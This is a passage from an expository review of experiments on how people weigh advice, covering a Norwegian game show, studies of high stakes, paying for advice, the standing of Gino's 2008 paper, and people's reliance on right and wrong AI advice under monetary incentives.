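The final round shows more clearly how contestants weighed the advice once they had it, because the pot varied between them, from NOK 3,000 to 90,000, with an average of 46,490. The pot's size was unrelated to WOA. But contestants built up the pot by winning earlier rounds, so those playing for the most money also had the most reason to trust themselves. Their success may have lowered their use of advice while the money raised it, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

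Løhre and Halkjelsvik did find a sign of this within individual contestants. When the share of earlier rounds a contestant had won without help rose by 50 percentage points, their WOA fell by about 0.5. The result only just reached significance (p = 0.044), and Løhre and Halkjelsvik treat it cautiously. They found no such relationship across all contestants. The final-round correlation also compares different contestants, so success probably didn't hide a large effect of money, though 39 cases are too few to rule that out.

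The high average WOA of 0.58 still needs explaining. The stakes are only one possible explanation, and the data provide some evidence about the others.

Contestants chose when to get advice, and people may value advice more if they have asked for it. But 40 of the 49 contestants saved some of their help until they more or less had to use it. The mean WOA was also no lower in the last two rounds (0.59) than in the first five (0.54), when asking was a free choice.

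Publicity is harder to rule out as a reason for contestants' use of advice. An average of 663,000 people watched the fifth season, and an adviser in the studio could explain her reasoning and look hurt if the contestant ignored her. Politeness toward a person in the room can't be the whole explanation, because contestants gave the average answer from their home town a mean weight of 0.61, compared with 0.63 for celebrities and 0.53 for friends and family, and the differences were not significant. But contestants may still have wanted someone to share the blame in front of an audience. They adopted the advice outright 22 per cent of the time, against 2 to 13 per cent in the laboratory studies that Løhre and Halkjelsvik compare.

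The difficulty of the questions may be enough to explain why advice got more weight on the show than the laboratory average. Nobody has much experience of estimating how many balloons a radio-controlled car can burst in 90 seconds. In two experiments by Gino and Moore, which Løhre and Halkjelsvik cite, participants gave advice a weight of about 0.4 on easy questions and just over 0.5 on hard ones. Both experiments paid for accuracy, so harder questions can close more than half of the gap without any change in pay.

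The greater use of advice did contestants little good, whatever its cause. Løhre and Halkjelsvik compared the actual results with those expected if every contestant had followed a fixed rule when advice was available for an estimate.

| Use of advice | Mean error (% of the answer scale) | Rounds won | Tied | Lost | Average winnings (NOK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As contestants actually used it | 22 | 58 | 13 | 76 | 21,000 |
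| Always ignore it | 22 | 59 | 5 | 83 | 19,600 |
| Always adopt it | 22 | 54 | 25 | 68 | 22,200 |
| Always average | 21 | 61 | 3 | 83 | 20,000 |

The differences in winnings are well within what chance would produce. The interval for the actual figure alone runs from 14,300 to 29,200. Contestants and advisers did better than random answers, which would have missed by about 33 per cent of the scale. But their errors usually went in the same direction, which also explains why the home-town figure was of so little use. Averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares, and the home-town answers were no more accurate than the contestants' own, even though in theory an average of hundreds or thousands of people deserves a weight close to 1 against one person's guess.

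Contestants were also not paid for accuracy in the usual sense, because they won a round by being closer than the average viewer, and a near miss earned nothing. The home-town average matched the national figure, which the contestant had to beat, 16 times out of 49, so copying it could easily end in a tie. Løhre and Halkjelsvik found that moving 95 per cent of the way toward the advice would not have exploited the rules better. The show is therefore direct evidence of how people treat advice when winning is worth a lot of money, but only indirect evidence of how they would treat it if each improvement in accuracy earned them more.

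### What very high pay changes

On the show, the effect of the sum was hard to separate from the effects of the round, the contestant's record and the cameras. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, avoided this problem by setting the level of pay themselves. Their participants were 1,236 college students in Nairobi. Some had no incentive to answer correctly, some could earn the usual laboratory payment, and others could earn a hundred times that, which was more than a month's income. Researchers sometimes run such experiments in poorer countries because their budgets can cover sums that matter to the participants.

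None of the tasks involved an adviser. Instead, the students faced four well-known sources of error:

- Base-rate neglect is the habit of ignoring how common something is. If 1 per cent of machines have a fault and a test gives the right result 90 per cent of the time, a machine that fails the test has only about an 8 per cent chance of being faulty, but many people would put it near 90.
- Anchoring is the pull that an irrelevant number exerts on a later estimate.
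- Failures of contingent thinking occur when people don't work out what would follow in each possible situation before they know which one they are in.
- Intuitive reasoning means giving the answer that springs to mind. The students took the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In its best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents for the ball, but the answer is 5.

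Judging by their response times, which rose by 40 per cent with very high stakes, the money did make students try harder. But their answers improved very slightly or not at all. Enke and colleagues found the largest gains where students relied less on their first intuition, which is where one would expect a second look to help. Someone who pauses over the price of the ball can check her answer with simple arithmetic. But a student who doesn't know how to combine a test result with the frequency of the fault can spend twice as long on the problem and still get it wrong. Very high pay did not come close to removing the bias in any of the four tasks.

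Some of these errors are closely related to mistakes people make with advice. Students who neglect base rates even with a month's income at stake will probably also neglect how rare an event is when a generally reliable adviser warns of it. Anchoring is even more closely related, because an adviser's estimate is a number people see before giving their own, and unlike a random anchor, they have some reason to believe it. If people can't ignore a number they know is irrelevant when a month's income depends on it, higher pay alone is unlikely to stop them from moving toward the estimate of an adviser who is wrong. The experiment doesn't test that directly, however, and egocentric discounting suggests that people often treat an adviser with more suspicion than they treat a random number.

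## Paying for the advice itself

People often have to pay for advice. The fee should affect whether they buy it, but not how closely they follow it afterwards.

In the earlier example, the decision-maker's errors have a standard deviation of 20 and her adviser's have a standard deviation of 10. If each unit of squared error costs her 1p, she expects to lose £4.00 using only her own estimate and 80p if she gives the advice its best weight, 0.8, so the advice is worth up to £3.20 to her. If she buys it for £2, her expected total cost is £2.80 at a weight of 0.8 and £3.00 if she adopts the advice outright to get her money's worth. She has spent the £2 either way, so the best weight is the same as if the advice had been free.

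People might still follow advice more closely after paying for it, for at least four reasons:

- Sunk cost. A person may use the advice because ignoring it would feel like wasting the money. This is a mistake, since she can't get the money back.
- Price as a sign of quality. If she knows little about the adviser, and better advisers tend to charge more, a high price is a sensible reason to expect good advice. It stops being one when she already knows how good the advice is.
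- Selection. The people who choose to buy may be the ones who know least or trust the adviser most. They would have followed the same advice just as closely if it had been free.
- Commitment to an adviser. Someone who has hired an adviser may want to believe that she chose well. This requires a choice but not necessarily money, so it could also affect someone who picked a free adviser.

In the experiments in *Willingness to pay for advice* (2008), people prompted to think analytically were willing to pay substantially more for advice than people prompted to rely on experience and intuition. The size of the difference depended on how much participants knew about the decision.

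### Three experiments on history dates

Gino (2008), in *Do we listen to advice just because we paid for it?*, tried to separate these explanations. Her procedure was much like Yaniv's, with questions about the dates of events in US history and advice drawn at random from earlier participants' answers. She told participants, who were mostly students, where the advice came from. She excluded history specialists, so the advisers knew about as much as the people they advised.

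In Study 1, 73 students answered two sets of fifteen questions. They could have free advice on one set and buy advice on the other for $4. They earned 40 cents for each estimate within ten years of the true date, so the paid advice had to produce ten extra correct answers out of fifteen to cover its cost. Advice from a fellow student was very unlikely to do that, but 41 of the 73 bought it. These buyers gave the paid advice a mean WOA of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the free advice among the 69 students who accepted it.

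This comparison is between about half the students and nearly all of them, so the gap could reflect who chose to buy advice. Gino therefore looked at how the buyers had treated free advice. They gave it a weight of only about 0.41, compared with 0.73 for paid advice, so a general liking for advice can't explain the difference. But they could have bought advice because they felt less sure about that particular set of questions. Gino partly addressed this by controlling for the range each student had given around the first estimate, and paid advice still got about 0.25 more weight.

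Study 2 removed the choice. All 88 participants received the same thirty estimates as advice, fifteen for each set, and Gino charged everyone $4 for the advice on one set. The mean WOA was 0.62 for the paid set and 0.42 for the free one. Selection and commitment to a chosen adviser can't explain this difference, because participants differed only in which set the $4 was supposedly for.

Study 3 examined why people gave paid advice more weight. Gino offered 168 people advice on ten questions, at a price of $1 for half of them and $2 for the others. Those who accepted knew that a coin toss would decide whether they had to pay. At each price, chance alone determined which of them paid, and the result of the toss gave them no information about the quality of the advice.

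| Study and price | Who received advice | Mean WOA, free | Mean WOA, paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, $4 | Those who wanted it | 0.46 (69 people) | 0.72 (41) |
| Study 1, $4, buyers only | The same people, free and paid | 0.41 (41) | 0.73 (41) |
| Study 2, $4 | Everyone, free and paid | 0.42 (88) | 0.62 (88) |
| Study 3, $1 | Those who wanted it, coin toss for the fee | 0.38 (21) | 0.51 (23) |
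| Study 3, $2 | Those who wanted it, coin toss for the fee | 0.47 (13) | 0.65 (23) |

### Is it really sunk cost?

Gino concluded that sunk cost was the most likely explanation, mainly because people who paid $2 gave the advice more weight than people who paid $1. But people who had agreed to risk $2 and then got the advice free also gave it more weight than their counterparts in the $1 group, 0.47 against 0.38 (p = 0.081). They had lost no money, so sunk cost can't explain that difference. Perhaps only people who were keener on advice accepted the higher price, or perhaps the higher price made the advice look better. Actually paying increased the weight by 0.18 at $2 and 0.13 at $1, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.45). Study 3 is therefore better evidence that paying for advice increases its weight than that a higher payment increases it further.

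Gino also asked participants to rate the accuracy of each piece of advice. The ratings had almost no correlation with the weight they gave the advice (r = 0.02), which she took as evidence against the idea that they used price as a sign of quality. But this result is odd, because people should follow advice more closely when they think it is accurate, whether or not they paid for it. The ratings may not have captured what participants thought. The coin toss is stronger evidence against the quality explanation, though it doesn't rule out an effect of the advertised price.

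Her statistics also make the effect look more certain than it is. Most of her tests average across participants and treat the questions as the sample. In Study 1 this gives a t of 11.82, which is good evidence that the effect held across the thirty questions but much weaker evidence that it would hold for other people. When she compared the buyers with themselves, the published degrees of freedom imply that the test included only 10 of the 41, and the equivalent test in Study 2 included 20 of the 88. The rest were probably dropped because this kind of test excludes anyone with a missing value, and WOA is missing whenever the advice matches the first estimate. Study 3 lost fewer people, and its test across participants also found an effect of paying (p = 0.003).

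If the effect is real and a fee increases reliance on every adviser equally, it helps people only when the adviser is good enough. With an equally knowledgeable adviser, the best weight on advice is about 0.5, so the fee in Study 2, which raised the weight from 0.42 to 0.62, moved participants from slightly too little reliance to slightly too much. Suppose instead that the decision-maker's errors have a standard deviation of 20. The same increase would cut her expected squared error by 37 per cent if the adviser's errors had a standard deviation of 10, but raise it by 61 per cent if theirs was 40.

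### Committing money to an adviser in advance

The 2004 experiment by Sniezek, Schrah and Dalal suggests that people may be more selective than this. Decision-makers estimated backpack prices and could earn a reward for accuracy. According to Gino, they decided how to divide part of that potential reward with their adviser, either before or after the task. Sniezek and colleagues found that committing the money in advance increased the use of expert advice, but not novice advice, and made the final estimates more accurate.

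Sunk cost alone would predict more use of novice advice as well. The result is also hard to reconcile with Gino's, because her advisers were no more expert than the participants. One possible reason is that giving up a share of possible earnings feels different from losing $4. Another is that advisers may have worked harder if they already knew their share. The decision-makers did place their extra reliance on better advisers, but they knew who the experts were, so the experiment doesn't show that paying in advance helps people recognise good advice for themselves.

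*Mechanisms for Enhancing the Credibility of an Adviser* (Patt, Bowles and Cash, 2006) tested prepayment with low-income participants in Zimbabwe. It used the Monty Hall game, in which one of three doors hides a prize and the player chooses a door. The host, who knows where the prize is, then opens another door that has no prize behind it, and the player can keep her door or switch. Switching wins two times out of three, but many people expect it to make no difference.

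In the first round, people who bought advice on how to win were more likely to follow it than people who got it free. In the second round, this difference lasted if the earlier advice had appeared right and shrank if it had appeared wrong. But the result of one game is a poor way to tell good advice from bad, because a player who follows sound advice to switch still loses a third of the time. Some buyers may have lost faith in a good adviser because of bad luck.

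Patt and colleagues also tested aligned incentives, where the adviser gains when the person she advises does well. They found only weak evidence that this increases trust. Gino points out that both this experiment and the one by Sniezek and colleagues used expert advisers, so people may have followed paid advice partly because they thought it was especially valuable.

### Paying for a clue instead of an opinion

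Robalo and Sayag (2013), in *Paying is Believing*, independently tested the same basic idea with 166 students in Amsterdam. The students paid for a piece of statistical evidence rather than another person's opinion, so the study isn't a replication of Gino's studies.

In each round, a computer was in one of two states, Left (40 per cent probability) or Right (60 per cent). Students chose a number, and the best choice was 20 if they were certain of Left and 80 if certain of Right. In about half the rounds, they could first see a ball from an urn of five. The urn held one black ball in the Left state and three in the Right, and the rest were white, so a black ball was evidence for Right.

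Robalo and Sayag let one group of students see the ball for free, gave a second group the option of paying to see it, and charged a third group for it whether they wanted it or not. The price was about 60 per cent of what an ideal user could expect to gain from the clue, so it was worth buying, unlike the advice in Gino's first study. All the students knew the contents of the urn in each state, so the price gave them no information about how good the evidence was.

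| Evidence | Best answer | Average answer, free ball | Bought ball | Compulsory fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black ball | 74 | 66.8 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| White ball | 44 | 41.8 | 38.0 | 35.3 |
| No ball | 58.5 | 54.9 | 56.1 | 56.0 |

Students who paid to see the ball shifted their answers further in the direction it indicated. A black ball should triple the odds of Right. In the model Robalo and Sayag fitted to the answers, students who saw the ball for free treated it as multiplying the odds by nearly four, and those who paid treated it as multiplying them by about seven. Students who chose to pay did not differ significantly from those who had to, which makes selection and commitment unlikely explanations for the larger shift.

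Paying brought students closer to the best answer after a black ball but further from it after a white one, because they were already reacting too strongly to white balls. In the published version, *Paying is believing*, Robalo and Sayag (2018) stress that the shift can bring people closer to the correct belief when they would otherwise underuse the evidence, as people usually do with advice. The fee did not help students work out which balls they were underusing.

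Sunk cost fits these results well, but Robalo and Sayag suggest that it may work through attention or effort. They think paying most likely led students to give more weight to the ball as a sign of the state it best matched. If paying had instead led students to neglect how likely each state was to begin with, their answers after a black ball would have moved toward 50, but they moved further away. The wider evidence on sunk costs is mixed. In the studies Robalo and Sayag review, people given a random discount on theatre season tickets attended less often, as the sunk-cost explanation predicts, but experiments that charged for health products in poorer countries found only weak effects.

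### The standing of the 2008 paper

Gino, who also co-wrote the experiments on easy and hard questions mentioned earlier, later became a professor at Harvard Business School. In 2021 she faced allegations of data fabrication and academic misconduct involving at least four of her studies, which she denies. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025. Chavez (2026) reports in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial* that a federal judge ruled against her in November 2026 on all eight claims in her lawsuit against the university. The judge emphasised that his ruling did not determine whether she had committed research misconduct.

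Gino has since asked the judge to reconsider his ruling on one claim, for breach of contract, and Harvard's defamation counterclaim against her is still pending. Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026), in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling in Harvard Lawsuit*, date the papers at issue to 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2020, which excludes the 2008 paper on paid advice.

Gino is the only author of the 2008 paper, so no co-author can describe how its data came about. She has posted no statement on the paper's page (*Living #136*) at Many Co-Authors, a website that collects information about the origin of the data in her articles. Her paper isn't the only evidence that paying for information increases its use, since Robalo and Sayag found a similar effect. But they measured it on a different scale and without a human adviser, so their result can't confirm her estimate that a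 fee adds about 0.2 to WOA.

### When someone else pays the fee

Participants in Gino's and in Robalo and Sayag's experiments paid for the advice out of their own earnings. An official who uses a forecast bought by her ministry has spent none of her own money, so sunk cost should affect her less, although she may dislike wasting public money. She may still take a high price as a sign of quality. Any commitment to the adviser is more likely to affect whoever signed the contract, who may not be the person using the forecast.

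A high price can also put people off advice when somebody else pays it. In the experiment by Ronayne and Sgroi, participants accepted good advice less often when the researchers paid the adviser $100 instead of 50 cents. In another version, paying the adviser an extra 25 cents for each person who accepted the advice had no detectable effect. Participants seem to have objected to the size of the adviser's pay, not to increasing it by accepting. They didn't pay the fee themselves, so the experiment can't show whether doing so would have made them more likely to accept the advice.

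None of these experiments used an AI adviser, so they don't show whether people rely more on an AI system when they pay for it. Comparing subscribers with free users wouldn't show this either, because subscribers have chosen to pay and may get a better model, which they should rely on more. A fairer test would offer everyone the same model, charge those who want it, and refund a random half of them before they see its answers.

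## Paying for accuracy when the adviser is an AI system

A chatbot will answer almost any question within seconds, usually for free. Someone with nothing at stake has little reason to do more than copy the answer. If she earns money for being right, she might check it, ignore it and work alone, or admit that she doesn't know. Several recent experiments have tested what people do when they are paid for right answers, however they reach them. Holstein and colleagues, by contrast, paid a bonus for answering without the AI.

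### When the advice is almost always wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people recruited online. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian cartoon, and could always write "I don't know". The researchers chose details that few people would have described on the internet, so that a language model would probably make something up. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got the questions wrong. The researchers wanted advice so poor that relying on it could not be a sensible way to save effort. They were not trying to measure how accurate AI is, and some stronger models often answered most of the questions correctly.

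In the first two experiments, nobody earned anything for accuracy. Participants without the AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions in one experiment and 44 per cent in the other. Those who could ask the AI declined to answer 6 and 3 per cent.

Studies 2 to 4 added a financial incentive for half the participants, who earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by writing "I don't know". They could therefore expect to gain from answering only when they were more likely to be right than wrong. In Studies 2 and 3, participants in the AI groups chose whether to ask for advice. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared beside every question. The advice came at random from three saved answers per question, 18 in all, so paid and unpaid participants got advice of the same quality.

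| | No AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI, unpaid | AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know", Study 2 (812 people) | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| "I don't know", Study 3 (843) | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| "I don't know", Study 4 (853) | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
| Right answers, Study 2 | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Right answers, Study 3 | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Right answers, Study 4 | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

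Paid participants asked for advice less often than unpaid ones. In Study 2, they asked an average of 4.93 times out of six, compared with 5.44 for unpaid participants. In Study 3, where every question came with a reminder of the payment rule, the averages were 4.53 and 5.27. Among participants with the AI, those who were paid gave more right answers than those who were not, but only a little over half as many as paid participants without the AI.

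As a result, paid participants with the AI lost an average of between 36 and 39 cents over the six questions under the payment rule, nearly as much as the flat fee of 30 pence. Without the AI, the average loss was between 3 and 7 cents. Anyone who wrote "I don't know" six times would have lost nothing. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that the incentives were modest, and leave open whether larger sums or a risk to people's reputations would have a larger effect.

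The penalty had roughly the intended effect on people without the AI. In Studies 3 and 4, they did not give more right answers when paid, but they gave fewer wrong ones, seemingly because they held back some of their weaker guesses. The share of attempted answers that were right rose from about 41 to 45 per cent in both studies.

### Confident and wrong

In Study 2, participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each question. Unpaid participants averaged 29.6 without the AI and 75.9 with it, although those with the AI were right much less often. Paid participants averaged 37.7 without the AI and 73.5 with it. Pay made people who worked alone somewhat more confident but had no clear effect on those who could ask the AI.

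This may help explain why the penalty did so little to bring back "I don't know". Someone who is 74 per cent sure of an answer expects to gain almost 5 cents by giving it, so answering makes sense to her. But paid participants with the AI in Study 2 lost more than 6 cents per question. As in the earlier example of an AI that overstates its confidence, a penalty for errors can't correct a mistaken belief that the advice is good.

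Before collecting the data, Marcoccia and colleagues registered a prediction that pay would make people say "I don't know" more often, but that this increase would be smaller when AI advice was available. The increase was not significantly smaller with the AI in any of the three studies. In Study 3, pay raised the rate by 9 percentage points without the AI and 6 with it. In Study 4, it raised the rate by 5 points without the AI and 6 with it. Combining the estimates from all three studies gives an increase about 2 points smaller with the AI, with a 95 per cent interval from 6 points smaller to 2 points larger.

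The comparison looks different in relative terms, but no more favourable to the prediction. In Study 3, pay multiplied the rate of "I don't know" answers by more than four among people with the AI, and by only 1.3 among people without it. But the AI had brought the rate so close to zero that, even after this increase, paid participants with the AI declined only one question in thirteen.

### Why these studies can't measure discrimination

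Paid participants with the AI gave more right answers, but this doesn't show that they had become better at telling good advice from bad, because there was hardly any good advice. Of the 18 saved answers, only one, a green turtle, is clearly correct under the scoring key. A second, white football shirts with blue trim, might also be correct, because "white" counts as a right answer. Someone who copied every answer would therefore get between 6 and 11 per cent right, close to the score of unpaid participants with the AI.

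When advice is nearly always wrong, any fall in reliance looks like an improvement. Suppose that pay reduces the share of advice people follow from 90 to 70 per cent, regardless of its quality, and that they are right 30 per cent of the time when they don't follow it. If all the advice is wrong, the share of right answers rises from 3 to 9 per cent. But if half the advice is right, the share falls from 48 to 44 per cent. Marcoccia and colleagues can't distinguish this general distrust from a better ability to spot errors with their design.

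Study 4 shows that fewer requests for advice can't fully explain the improvement. Participants saw the AI's answer whether they wanted it or not, yet pay still raised the share of right answers from 7 to 14 per cent. The share of wrong answers fell by 13 points, and the share of "I don't know" answers rose by about 6. So some paid participants saw wrong advice and still answered correctly.

Paid participants who had the AI may also have looked up answers elsewhere, since the researchers didn't record whether anyone did. But paid participants without the AI had just as much reason to search, and in Studies 3 and 4 they got no more answers right than unpaid ones. More likely, some people already had a reasonable idea of the answer and would have abandoned it for the AI's if nothing had been at stake.

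### An AI that is sometimes right

An experiment can measure discrimination only if it includes both good and bad advice, as Study 3 of *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) did. In that study, 450 people recruited online solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. For six of the puzzles, participants could open a chat window and ask OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. The remaining puzzle, at a random position, came without the AI.

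Of the 450 participants, 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer. They also learned immediately after each answer whether it was correct. The other 212 received no bonus and no feedback.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice (chat opened) | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed wrong advice (chat opened) | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Rejected wrong advice (chat opened) | 20.0% | 42.3% |
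| Right answers when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Right answers without the AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |

With the bonus and feedback, participants rejected wrong advice more than twice as often and followed right advice slightly more. The gap between how often they followed right and wrong advice widened from about 8 percentage points to 35, which is discrimination in the sense used here. General distrust of the AI would not explain this change, because it would have made participants follow less of the right advice too. Rejecting wrong advice also usually led to the right answer. In the paid group, participants who had opened the chat rejected the wrong advice and solved the puzzle in 37 per cent of cases, and rejected it but got the puzzle wrong in about 5 per cent.

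The follow and rejection rates cover only the puzzles on which participants opened the chat, which they did a little over half the time in the first two experiments. The bonus and feedback may have changed who opened it, and when. A participant who wanted the money might have solved the puzzle first and then used the AI to confirm her answer. Shaw and Nave didn't record first answers, so she would count as following right advice or rejecting wrong advice, but she could tell which it was only because she had already solved the puzzle.

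The accuracy figures avoid this problem because they include puzzles on which participants never opened the chat. Accuracy rose by 12.5 points when the AI was right and by 14.8 when it was wrong. If participants had simply relied less on the AI, accuracy would have fallen when it was right. But the largest improvement, 22 points, came on the puzzle without the AI, so the bonus and feedback evidently made people better at solving the puzzles, which would also make them better at spotting a wrong answer.

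Bad advice still did considerable harm. Participants with the bonus and feedback were right about 19 points less often when the AI was wrong than when they had no AI. Over all the puzzles with the AI, they got 63.3 per cent right, compared with 64.2 per cent without it, so having the AI gained them nothing overall. In the other group, the AI raised accuracy from 42.4 to 49.6 per cent. An adviser who is right half the time can help someone who usually gets the puzzle wrong, but is much less use to someone who usually solves it. (The figures without the AI are less precise, because each participant answered only one such puzzle.)

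Participants also did not seem to sense which of their answers relied on bad advice. Their average confidence was about the same whether the AI was right or wrong, and the bonus and feedback did not clearly change it.

In another experiment with the same kind of puzzle, Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds for each question. These participants followed correct advice less often than those without a limit (67 against 80 per cent), but followed wrong advice about as often (72 against 75 per cent). This suggests that time pressure makes people less selective, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

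### Was it the money or the feedback?

Shaw and Nave always gave the bonus and feedback together, so their experiment can't show which of the two improved discrimination. Feedback alone might have been enough, because a participant who copies the AI's answer and immediately learns that it was wrong has a reason to check the next one. Even someone who never asks the AI learns from feedback that the obvious answer can be wrong.

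There is reason to think that feedback caused most of the improvement. Enke and colleagues offered students in Nairobi more than a month's income for right answers on tasks that included the Cognitive Reflection Test, and saw very little improvement. A 20-cent bonus and a lottery entry would therefore be unlikely to raise unaided accuracy by 22 points on their own. However, the two groups of participants were very different, and online participants with money at stake may have looked up answers despite instructions not to use outside help.

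### What the AI shows

What an AI shows people also affects how much its mistakes mislead them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked participants to check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web to help them, and the researchers varied how much of its work each group saw.

Jain and colleagues examined 280 sentences for which the AI's confidence in its verdict was low. Without help, participants were right 71.3 per cent of the time where the AI's verdict was right, and 61.5 per cent where it was wrong. When they saw only the AI's search results and the passages it had selected as evidence, these figures rose to 79.3 and 64.0 per cent. When they also saw its reasoning and verdict, accuracy rose to 86 per cent where the verdict was right, but fell significantly below the unaided level where it was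 wrong.

The evidence by itself gave participants something to check without giving them a conclusion. But after the same pool of people had had more practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent, and the evidence no longer helped. Seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate on the difficult sentences.

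### Twenty times the stake

*Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Milano-Bicocca (Introzzi, 2025), varied the size of the reward while giving everyone feedback. Participants saw a cloud of moving dots for half a second and judged which way most of the orderly ones were going. An answer within 10 degrees of the true direction counted as right. Participants gave a first answer and their confidence in it, saw an artificial adviser's answer and confidence, and gave a final answer. After every trial, they learned the true direction.

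Each participant worked with two simulated advisers. One was about as accurate as the participant. The other was 20 percentage points more accurate, and its confidence was a more reliable sign of whether it was right. Introzzi told participants how accurate they and each adviser had been, so they had far more information than Yaniv's students.

On low-stakes trials, a right answer was worth €1 and a wrong one cost €0.50. On high-stakes trials, the amounts were €20 and €10. Introzzi ran two versions of the experiment. In one, the stake changed from trial to trial and appeared only after participants gave their first answer, so it could affect what they did with the advice but not how hard they had looked at the dots. In the other, the stake changed between blocks of trials.

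Higher stakes tended to make participants take longer, but didn't noticeably improve the accuracy of their final answers. The adviser's quality did more to improve their use of advice than the size of the stake. Introzzi also compared how far participants moved toward the advice with how far they should have moved according to a statistical model, given everything they knew. If the model's weight on the advice was 0.8 and a participant used 0.4, she would score 0.6 out of 1 on that trial. Even with full information, participants didn't use the advice as well as they could have.

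The stakes were also much smaller than they looked. Introzzi based the payment on the average result of the high-stakes trials plus the average of the low-stakes ones, and capped total earnings at €25. When the stake changed from trial to trial, each participant faced about 60 high-stakes trials, so getting one right instead of wrong raised the payment by about 50 cents, not €30. On a low-stakes trial, the difference was about 2 cents. Participants who saw €20 on the screen may still have felt a lot was at stake, but the thesis doesn't show what people would do if one mistake really cost them €10.

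### Comparing the designs

| Experiment | Quality of advice | Advice chosen or imposed | Feedback | Pay | Effect on overall reliance | Effect on discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Studies 2 and 3 | Almost always wrong | Chosen | None | 10 cents won or lost per answer | Fewer requests for advice | Cannot be measured |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 4 | Almost always wrong | Imposed | None | 10 cents won or lost per answer | Probably lower, as wrong answers fell | Cannot be measured |
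| Shaw and Nave, Study 3 | Right or wrong at random | Chosen | After each answer, for the paid group only | 20 cents and a lottery entry per right answer | Somewhat lower once people had opened the chat | Better, but pay and feedback came together |
| Introzzi | As accurate as the participant, or 20 points better | Imposed | After each answer, for everyone | €20 won or €10 lost, against €1 and €0.50, averaged over trials | No clear change; slower decisions | No clear gain in accuracy |

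Introzzi's participants got feedback at both levels of pay, so comparing the two levels isolates the effect of money, which seems to have been small. That fits the suspicion that feedback caused most of the effect in Shaw and Nave's experiment.

The tasks also differed in how well people could check an answer by trying harder. People can catch a wrong answer to a puzzle like the bat and ball with simple arithmetic. But a participant who has forgotten the colour of a cartoon turtle can't recover it by thinking harder, and someone who has watched the dots for half a second can't watch them again.

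## Harm to others and the choice between a human and an algorithm

In most of the experiments so far, decision-makers risked only their own money. A doctor who misjudges a scan may lose nothing herself, but the patient could die. If she cares about the patient, the risk of serious harm should make her think more carefully, much as having a large sum of money at stake would.

It is less obvious which adviser she will then prefer. Suppose a computer program reads 70 per cent of scans correctly and a specialist reads 60 per cent. Choosing the specialist means ten more mistakes in every hundred scans. Ten missed tumours do far more harm than ten missed sprains, so someone who wants to prevent harm has more reason to choose the program when the illness is serious.

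A decision-maker may feel more strongly that a person should decide when someone's life or liberty is at risk. A person can listen to the patient, notice something unusual and be held accountable for the result. The decision-maker may also doubt that an average success rate applies to this patient, or may want someone to share the blame. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, warns against treating all resistance to AI as irrational, because some of it comes from a concern for human agency and dignity. People with this concern may knowingly accept more mistakes to have a human decide.

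### Six services with the same odds

Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, tested whether people are more or less likely to choose an algorithm over human experts when the possible consequences are more serious. They asked 143 students at a German university to imagine running a business that provides one of six services. Each student chose whether an algorithm or human experts would carry out the service, knowing that the algorithm succeeded 70 per cent of the time and the experts 60 per cent.

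Students received €2 for taking part and another €4 if the service succeeded, which was decided by drawing a card. The chance of success was 70% if they had chosen the algorithm and 60% if they had chosen the experts, so choosing the experts cost them 40 cents on average, whatever the service. Before choosing, they rated how serious the situation was from 0 to 10.

| Service | Average rating of seriousness | Chose the algorithm |
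|---|---|---|
| Reading MRI scans | 9.42 | 54% (13 of 24) |
| Driving passengers | 8.88 | 52% (13 of 25) |
| Assessing criminal case files | 8.68 | 45% (10 of 22) |
| Selecting recipes | 7.87 | 61% (14 of 23) |
| Matching people for dates | 6.33 | 75% (18 of 24) |
| Forecasting the weather | 5.52 | 76% (19 of 25) |

Filiz and colleagues predicted that students would think harder about grave decisions and choose the algorithm more often. But 50.7 per cent chose it for the three grave services, compared with 70.8 per cent for the three trivial ones (p = 0.014). The students had passed a test of the rules and knew the odds, so even those who chose the experts had the information they needed to see which option was better. Because the algorithm was always better, the experiment can't show whether the gravity of a decision affects how well people tell good advice from bad.

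The services also differed in how familiar their automation was. In 2020, people were used to computer weather forecasts but not to driverless cars. Filiz and colleagues examined all ten ways of dividing the six services into two groups of three. Dividing them into grave and trivial produced the largest gap in how often students chose the algorithm, but dividing them by how common automation already was came second, at 53 against 68 per cent (p = 0.056). Any one of the ten divisions has a one-in-ten chance of producing the largest gap by chance alone. The evidence that gravity itself made the difference is therefore weaker than suggested by the p-value of 0.014, which treats the students as the sample and ignores how few services there were.

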